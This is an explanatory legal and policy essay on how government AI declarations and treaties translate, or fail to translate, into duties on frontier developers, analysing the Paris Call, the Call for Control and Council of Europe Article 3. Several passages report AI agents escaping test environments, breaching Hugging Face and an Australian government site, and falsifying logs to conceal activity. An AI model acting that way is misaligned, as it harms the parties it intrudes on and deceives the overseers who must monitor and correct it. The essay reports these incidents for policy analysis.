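# How agreements between governments on AI become binding duties on private companies

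## Whom an agreement between governments binds

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and governments have responded to the risks largely by making agreements with one another. An agreement between governments ordinarily creates duties for governments. A company acquires a duty only when a state with authority over it passes a law or applies an existing one.

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a short statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" (testing a model before its release) and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Despite the word "mandatory", the statement gave no company a new legal duty. A company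 can make testing compulsory for its own staff and later drop the rule, and only a legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute, can take that choice away. As the Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), governments would still have to negotiate a mandatory testing regime. The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* that China and the United States, the global leaders in AI, had not joined. Those two governments have the most direct authority over the leading companies.

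Those companies are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Membership in this group changes as the best models improve. In late 2026, the four that matter most are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) lists all four among the employers of staff who signed an open letter in July 2026. Chinese companies also belong to the group if their models come close to the top. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that such laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations.

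### Treaties and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states (or bodies such as the EU) that is binding under international law, whatever its title. This definition follows the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties but covers only those between states. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) covers treaties to which international organisations are parties.

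Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states that wrote it meant international law to govern it, not on whether they called it a charter, a memorandum or an agreement. A declaration is a political text that states or companies sign without taking on legal duties. The September Call and the Paris Call are both declarations. Ten AI companies signed the Paris Call alongside six governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

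Lawyers also use "declaration" to mean a formal statement that a party attaches to a treaty to explain how it will apply it. Several states, for example, declared when they joined the climate treaties that the ordinary rules on a state's responsibility for breaches would continue to apply. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, recalled these declarations in 2025.

Political declarations are a form of soft law, meaning principles, codes and standards that guide conduct but are not legally binding. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), by the research programme K4DD, observed that governments can adopt non-binding texts faster than binding ones, and that more participants join because non-compliance has no built-in consequences. The lack of consequences also allows a government or company to sign and then do nothing.

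A concrete clause makes the binding alternative easier to follow. This one is invented, and it will serve as the worked example under the name of the sample duty:

> Each state must make frontier developers report serious incidents within 72 hours and admit outside evaluators.

It rewrites two of the requests in the September Call, shared reporting of serious safety incidents and access for evaluators, as a treaty obligation. As worded, the obligation still falls on "each state".

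### Signature, ratification and entry into force

If governments put the sample duty into a treaty, they can agree that signature alone will bind them, as Article 12 of the Vienna Convention allows. Often, though, they sign subject to ratification, a later formal act by which a state consents to be bound. A state commonly ratifies by depositing a document with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records.

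A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. The negotiators can set the conditions for this, but if they set none, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Framework Convention), for instance, needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and then a three-month wait, as Cooper, Young and Choi explained in *CoE Convention on AI* (2024).

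The Vienna Convention's own history shows how long this can take. States drew it up in 1969, and Britain ratified it on 25 June 1971, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. For the eight and a half years in between, Britain was what the convention calls a "contracting State". It had consented to be bound by the treaty, but the treaty did not yet bind anyone. Britain became a party in 1980. A party is a state or international organisation that has ratified a treaty and is bound by it once it is in force.

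Signing does have one legal effect in the meantime. Under Article 18 of the convention, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has already ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

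This duty requires little. A government that had signed the sample duty would not have to pass a reporting law, appoint a regulator or ask developers for anything. It might break Article 18 if it passed a law forbidding its developers to admit outside evaluators, since that would defeat what it had signed before it took effect. Inaction would probably not break Article 18. A signatory can also end its Article 18 duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

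Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26), and none of them may use its internal law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). A government whose parliament votes down the reporting law is therefore still in breach. A state that never joined has no obligations under the treaty unless it consents to them (Article 34), so developers based there would be subject to the sample duty only to the extent that a party's law could apply to them abroad.

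### What a state answers for when a company causes harm

Companies cannot ratify treaties, and under international law a state generally does not answer for their conduct. In its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, explained that international lawyers avoid holding a state responsible for the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation, though this is possible in theory. They do so partly to limit a state's responsibility to what it does as an organisation, and partly to recognise that private people act on their own account.

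Attribution is the technical term for attaching an act or omission to a state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as ministries and the police. It is also responsible for the conduct of private people when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and in a few other cases, such as when it later adopts their conduct as its own. If a developer ran a cyber operation on a defence ministry's orders, the state would be responsible for the operation. But taxing a developer or granting its charter does not by itself make a state responsible when the developer trains models for sale.

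The Straits Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software. There is no sign that a government ordered the hack, so under the ordinary rules it was OpenAI's conduct and not an act of the United States. Another government that wanted to complain to the United States would have to argue that the United States itself had a duty to prevent such intrusions and failed to meet it.

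A due diligence duty requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by private parties, but not to guarantee the result. The idea dates back at least to 1923, when assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who replied that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice. The International Law Commission illustrated the same principle with the seizure of an embassy. The host state is not responsible for what the private intruders did, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building or to regain control of it.

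The International Court of Justice gave the fullest recent statement in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that a state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, not simply because the desired result isn't achieved. Where private companies produce the emissions, the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate them, so the companies' conduct need not be attributed to the state. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the obligation to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. She adds that this obligation extends to monitoring and enforcement, and that the standard of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm.

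It is uncertain how far this helps with AI. Advisory opinions carry a good deal of authority but are not binding, and the judges were answering a question about greenhouse gases. They relied in part on a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment under customary law, which binds states generally whether or not they have joined a treaty. Anyone who wants a similar duty for AI has to argue by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable for harm that crosses borders, but even if a court accepted it, the result would be a general duty to regulate dangerous systems with care. States would still need a treaty to set a specific requirement such as a 72-hour deadline.

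The sample duty goes further than due diligence in one respect. According to the International Law Commission, a state that fails to enact a particular law required by a treaty breaches the treaty, and other parties need not show any damage. A party with no reporting law would thus be in breach even if no incident ever happened. The position is less clear if the state passes the law and funds an inspectorate, but a developer hides an incident anyway. The state is in breach every time a developer misses the deadline if "must make" requires a result, but not if it requires only serious effort. Drafters would do well to specify which reading applies, since a government may be willing to accept only the second.

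Under either reading, a developer that reports nothing breaks no domestic law if its state has passed none requiring reports, but its government is in breach towards the other parties.

### The steps from a text to a company

Governments can give orders to AI companies when domestic law gives them the power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, an episode that RUSI examined in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The directive was addressed to the company by name and did not require a treaty. An international commitment has to go through more steps before it binds a company in this way, and it can fail at each one.

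1. Agreed text: the negotiators settle on wording so loose that almost any conduct satisfies it.
2. Ratification: governments sign and never ratify, or too few of them ratify for the treaty to enter into force.
3. Implementing legislation, the domestic law that carries out a state's treaty duties, usually by placing duties on people and companies: a state becomes a party and its legislature passes nothing.
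4. A regulator with powers: the law names an authority that can request documents but cannot inspect, give orders or stop a release.
5. A specific duty: the law demands "appropriate transparency", and no company can tell what it has to file or when.
6. Detection: a company breaks the rule and nobody outside it notices.
7. Penalty: the regulator proves the breach, and the fine costs less than compliance would have.

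The order can vary. Some states legislate before they ratify, and in some countries courts can apply a self-executing treaty directly, without step 3. A state can also start at step 3 without a treaty, as California and New York did. Their laws also illustrate step 4. Just Security reported in June 2026 that both laws require frontier developers to disclose their models' capabilities, but that neither lets regulators halt a deployment.

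The company itself can also fail to detect an intrusion. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. A regulator that depended on the company's reports would not have known about them either. Governments also have to watch each other through verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that others are keeping it.

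If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, a commitment would pass all seven about 21% of the time. The 80% is made up, and independence is doubtful, since a government keen enough to ratify an agreement is also more likely to legislate. Still, with so many steps, a successful summit is weak evidence that a commitment will take effect at companies.

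### What the sample duty would require of a company

If the sample duty were fully in force, a frontier developer would have to watch its systems closely enough to notice when something went wrong. It would need people with the authority to decide, at any hour, whether an incident was serious. It would also have to send the regulator a report within 72 hours and let outside evaluators examine its models. If it did none of this, it would face a penalty.

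In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. An implementing law worded to cover only released products would not have applied to any of these incidents.

The clause also does not fix when the 72 hours begin. According to an op-ed published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days (*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). If the 72 hours run from the start of an incident, the deadline in that case would have passed a day before the four days were up. If they run from when the company finds out, Anthropic would not have had to report its three intrusions until it went looking, and a company that never looked would never have to report any. The second rule is fairer to a developer acting in good faith, but it works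 only if companies also have a separate duty to monitor.

The implementing law would also have to define "admit outside evaluators." Otherwise, a developer could give an evaluator an ordinary account on the public version of its model and claim to have complied. The law would have to state who counts as an evaluator, whether access extends to unreleased models and test records, and how long before a release access must begin.

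## What governments have agreed on AI and what it asks of companies

None of the declarations that governments have signed on AI is as definite as the sample duty. For example, none sets a deadline for reporting an incident. The declarations differ in how much they ask of companies, and much of the difference is in the verbs they use. A developer or government that "commits to" doing something has made a promise that others can publicly hold it to, while one that only "recognises the importance" of doing it has promised nothing.

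### The texts before 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Governments that adhere to them agree to promote principles such as transparency and accountability, which "AI actors" (roughly, anyone who builds or operates an AI system) should follow. The principles use no wording stronger than "should" for these actors, and the OECD has no power over a company that ignores them.

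In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those developers to be open about how they measure and reduce the dangers. The United States and China both signed, but neither has signed either of the two major declarations of 2026.

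The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, addressed companies directly in its Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, and companies follow it voluntarily. In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, essentially a standard questionnaire about how a company applies the code. Companies write their own answers and the OECD publishes them. Outsiders can then compare developers, but they have to take the answers largely on trust.

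### Evian and the Call for Control

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. They said in a joint statement that they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Those tasks all fall to public officials. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let chosen countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models. The scheme would cover access to models, and a company could join without changing any of its testing.

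The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the last day of the G7 summit, along with the heads of six smaller developers listed in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the leaders for rules, telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

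The September Call for Control went further, because its signatories asked companies for something specific. Press reports disagree about who signed. The list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission; Finland's president and prime minister are both on it. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The statement was open to new endorsements, so another country may have joined overnight. The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates are on the Finnish list. Britain and France are not on that list, as the Hindustan Times noted.

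The leaders "call for" companies to develop safety protocols, with testing and outside evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations to "further develop and coordinate" common standards, including shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

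"Explore" is a weak verb, since a government could satisfy it by sending a diplomat to one meeting about the idea. President Stubb was firmer in a Finnish press release, where he encouraged UN members to take steps to create such bodies (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Prime Minister Støre of Norway compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories didn't set the thresholds or suggest who should.

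Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misread the problem because governments are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his argument that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He expected the irresponsible conduct to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

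He is surely right about the speed. But laws against intrusion apply after an agent has broken into something, and the leaders were asking for tests before release. Governments can also negotiate a treaty while prosecutors bring cases under those laws.

### The Security Council and the argument over central control

Two days after the Call, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. Unlike a summit, it can make decisions that bind every UN member. As far as press reports show, this meeting produced speeches but no resolution.

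Some of the most specific requests came from people who build the technology. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards, verification and international incident reports, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Two American companies were thus asking for more international coordination than their own government would accept.

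Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence* (2026). He said that Americans' elected representatives will regulate for Americans, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also argued that the United States, as the leader in the field, had already acted to keep development safe, so nobody had a reason to pause it or to constrain it with new global structures.

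He also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and wanted the UN to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. President Trump had given an economic reason the day before, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

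Russia's position was similar on one point. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and wanted any dialogue to rest on consensus and stay between governments. The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so binding Council rules look very unlikely for now. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was more open. He called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but also said countries should be free to choose which AI technology they use, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*.

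The governments behind the Call argue mainly that the risks cross borders, which Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave as Singapore's reason for joining. Støre added that the most capable models have to be developed at a pace that lets people keep control, and that this takes political decisions. Stubb said that countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation is the right choice. France and Britain had not signed the Call, but they made similar arguments at the Council. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the early regulation of the atom. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies.

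The democratic argument seems good against an international body with the power to license or ban models, because voters could not remove the people who run it. It is much weaker against shared incident reports, and the United States was arranging something like that with China in the same week. The argument also assumes that national legislatures will act, but Trump has argued that his country needs no new AI-specific regulation, The Indian Express noted. Australia's prime minister told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia's parliament can legislate for Australians, as Kratsios recommends, but it has little practical say over how a laboratory in San Francisco tests its agents.

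The Call's backers have not explained how they would bring in the United States or China. An institution without those countries would have no authority where companies build the leading models.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 and met again in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation at the second meeting dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covers only their own arsenals and places no duties on companies.

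Talks between the United States and China revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September but did not reach a formal AI agreement. The two governments planned to keep talking about "superintelligence", Trump's word for AI, and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents.

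According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He said they also expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange does not oblige anyone to test models.

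The channel also depends on governments knowing about incidents, and they may not know about all of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree, he said, on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. So the channel needs something very like the first half of the sample duty before it can work properly.

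The threshold could be hard to settle. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models breached Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

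The White House had said the next round of talks would take place by November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described them as upcoming and reported that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear whether the session took place before the month ended. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

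### The Paris Call, clause by clause

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed. It calls for more from developers than any other 2026 text does.

Two published lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list at the end of the full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety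 and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI.

The nine countries on the Dutch list are the same nine that took part in the meeting. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names eight participating countries besides France, and separately names the same six signatories that Canada lists. The most likely explanation is that a Dutch official copied the attendance list, but this is a guess, and Global News also counted Japan among the first endorsers. Six governments certainly signed, and the other three may have.

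There is less doubt about who did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent took part but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google was the only company on Chan's list for the Evian lunch that did not later sign in Paris, if the Canadian list is right about Sakana AI.

The first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Policymakers, researchers and developers "are committed to establishing" it together, but no one in particular has to write the first draft, and the signatories set no date for one. They also "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This promise is fairly concrete, but the signatories named nobody to decide which findings are sensitive. In practice, that leaves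 the decision to whoever ran the evaluation.

The second commitment in the Paris Call concerns responsibility. All the signatories commit to "ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", under official oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. But these standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so national governments decide what the duty requires, and a developer has nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the authorities at home are American, and the US government has not signed. A European authority may also be competent when they sell in Europe, but its own law already binds them there, so the Paris Call adds little.

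Governments promise less than developers do here. In the declaration, they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The French presidency's version was stronger. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which drew on the presidency's communiqué, reported that policymakers had committed themselves to clarifying those responsibilities. A minister who never introduces a liability bill would break that commitment but could still comply with the declaration.

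Developers' own commitments include disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This commitment is unqualified, but it doesn't specify when they will disclose this information or to whom ("publicly" appears in ABC Color's version but not in the English text). A company could inform a regulator in confidence after releasing a model and still claim to have met the commitment.

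Developers also promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories did not specify who judges what is appropriate, so each developer can judge for itself. The words about existing practices may matter even more, because a company that already gives one evaluator two weeks with a finished model can argue that it has promised nothing further. The second half of the sample duty, to admit outside evaluators, has no such qualifiers.

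The most demanding promise is that developers will put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model they control, including one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. The promise is not softened by a qualifier such as "as appropriate". Covering internal use matters because the intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, before any release. However, a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then download and run) no longer controls the copies, so the promise no longer covers them. The text also doesn't specify when a developer should use the mechanism, and Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits.

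The wording after that is weaker. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, which means altering an open model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They "recognize the importance" of internal governance with real-time monitoring and protection for internal researchers. They are also "committed to working on" a clear governance structure, which a company could do without ever putting one in place.

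**The third commitment**, to systems for information sharing, reporting and early warning, comes closest to the first half of the sample duty. Its opening sentence is firm enough, describing policymakers, researchers and developers as all "committed" to these systems. On the details, though, the signatories only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The commitment doesn't require anyone to report a specific kind of incident to a specific office by a deadline.

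The one definite promise governments make in this part is to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A government may well have to pass a law to keep this promise, because a confidential channel alone won't stop a company from firing an employee who uses it.

Suppose a signatory's AI agents escape a test and break into another company's servers. The developer has promised to have a means of shutting them down, so it has broken its word if it has none. It has not promised to tell a government within three days or to let an outsider examine the model that escaped. If it breaks its promise on shutdown, the other signatories can only complain.

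### Whether such texts are worth having

The French Center for AI Safety, CeSIA, complained that the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement, as Stanciuc reported. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and the French communiqué had no timetable or sanctions regime, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the content was "what we need", but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before."

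The defence of such texts is that they build shared standards that laws can later use. According to Global News, a repository in a standard format would let people compare models and would cut through the cryptic warnings that companies often issue about their own products. Countries with different laws could use the same repository. Libnanews reported that after the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly argued for more exchange on risk assessment while accepting that states might monitor models in different ways.

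The definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act, which binds companies, closely follows the earlier one in the OECD's non-binding principles. An agreed scale for incidents could be adopted into binding law in the same way, and a legislature could enact the sample duty much more easily if a definition of "serious incident" already existed.

The defence works better for definitions and formats than for conduct. A regulator can copy a classification scheme into a statute years later and lose little by the delay. A promise to admit evaluators is useful only while the company keeps it, and a developer under commercial pressure can drop it just when it matters most. Martin-Bariteau's objection therefore still applies to the promises about behaviour, even if the shared standards prove useful. It will be worth checking in a year whether the public repository exists and contains anything awkward.

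| Text | Addressees | What it asks of companies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments and "AI actors" | To follow broad principles such as transparency | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments and frontier developers | To take responsibility for safety and be open about their plans | None |
| Hiroshima code (2023) and OECD reporting framework (2025) | Developers of advanced AI | Eleven voluntary actions and a published questionnaire | Publicity only |
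| G7 statement at Evian (June 2026) | Finance officials, regulators, cybersecurity experts | Nothing in the tasks reported | None reported |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Companies, governments, UN members | Testing before release and independent evaluation | None; the proposed institution does not exist |
| US-China incident channel (planned, 2026) | The two governments | Nothing | None; alert thresholds not public |
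| Paris Call (November 2026) | Governments, developers, researchers | Disclosure, a means of shutdown, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None of its own; standards left to national authorities |

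## The Council of Europe convention and its choice about private companies

The Framework Convention is the only treaty that governments have written specifically for AI. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations. The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

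Parties to the treaty must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing obligations to a new technology, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) notes that they did not intend to create any new human rights. For instance, a state that must protect people from discrimination must also protect them from discrimination by software.

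### The choice in Article 3

Article 3 deals with companies in two parts. The first requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A party therefore cannot exclude a company that screens benefit claims under contract to a welfare office.

The second part covers all other private actors, and therefore most of what a frontier developer does. Each party must "address risks and impacts" arising from these actors' activities. It must state in a declaration attached to the treaty whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can later change its declaration to switch from either option to the other.

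The second option can require very little of a government. According to the explanatory report, a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it does not necessarily have to legislate, because "administrative and voluntary measures" may be enough. On this reading, a government could claim to have met its obligation by publishing some guidance and persuading a few developers to sign a pledge. The drafters expected the approaches of such governments to "develop over time" but set no deadline.

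This discretion has two limits. The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so another party could argue that the treaty requires more. Article 3 also forbids a party from using the clause to limit its other human rights obligations, some of which may already require it to protect people from companies.

A party that chooses the first option takes on much more. It must have measures on transparency, accountability, privacy and equal treatment. It must also ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest a decision and have somewhere to complain. Article 16 also requires risk management, including monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use.

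Even these obligations are much vaguer than the sample duty. Article 16 leaves each state to decide when testing is appropriate and who should carry it out, and no article sets a deadline for reporting an incident or gives outside evaluators a right of access. Article 25 comes closest to incident reporting. Under it, governments exchange information with each other, "as appropriate", about risks, including those arising in the private sector. All these obligations fall on "each Party", so a developer cannot breach the Framework Convention, whichever option its government chooses.

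Article 3 also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, which could have excluded the intrusions that developers disclosed in 2026, since these happened during testing. But the exemption does not apply if a developer tests a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes from a test and reads strangers' files plausibly interferes with their privacy. The limit on the exemption seems to depend on how the developer ran the test rather than on what it intended, so tests like these probably fall within the treaty. The state would still only have to do what it had promised for private actors in general.

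### The exemption for national security

The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work.

The treaty's exemption for national security is qualified. A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the party's democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the purpose of the activity. The explanatory report applies it "regardless of the type of entities" involved, so it covers a developer working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself.

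Suppose a developer licenses one model to a tax office, a bank and an intelligence service. The treaty automatically covers the tax office's use. Whether its principles apply to the bank depends on the party's declaration. The intelligence service's use is exempt to the extent that it protects national security, but that exemption does not extend to the other two customers. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake. It creates no international body that could overrule a government's view of what its national security requires.

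The United States had wanted the convention to cover national security. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a history of the negotiations based partly on interviews with participants, reports two American arguments. One was that a government such as China's could then not join without accepting limits on how its security services use AI. The other was that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate to agree, because member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's AI Act. The United States eventually gave way. Civil society groups feared that the exemption would be used to excuse abuses of all kinds, but they did secure the wording about international law.

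### How the clause on companies came about

The EU wanted the treaty to go further in covering private companies. The Commission proposed covering them by default, with a right for each party to opt out, and argued that leaving them out would "undermine the treaty's effectiveness". This also suited the EU domestically, since the AI Act it was then negotiating would bind both public and private bodies.

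American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law. The Biden administration could do little to regulate private companies through executive orders, and it did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position.

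Every party must address the risks from private AI in some way and declare which option it has chosen. Hoxtell describes the result as an opt-in, in which companies stay outside the treaty unless a party chooses to bring them in, but this is accurate only for the treaty's detailed principles. The Commission won the requirement to declare, a small gain over a pure opt-in, which would have let a government ignore private AI entirely.

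The Council of Europe may have been an awkward place to seek stronger duties on private companies. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting affected how the treaty deals with both public authorities and private actors. The organisation's best-known institution, the European Court of Human Rights, hears complaints against states, not companies, so the Council's lawyers are used to dealing with companies through governments.

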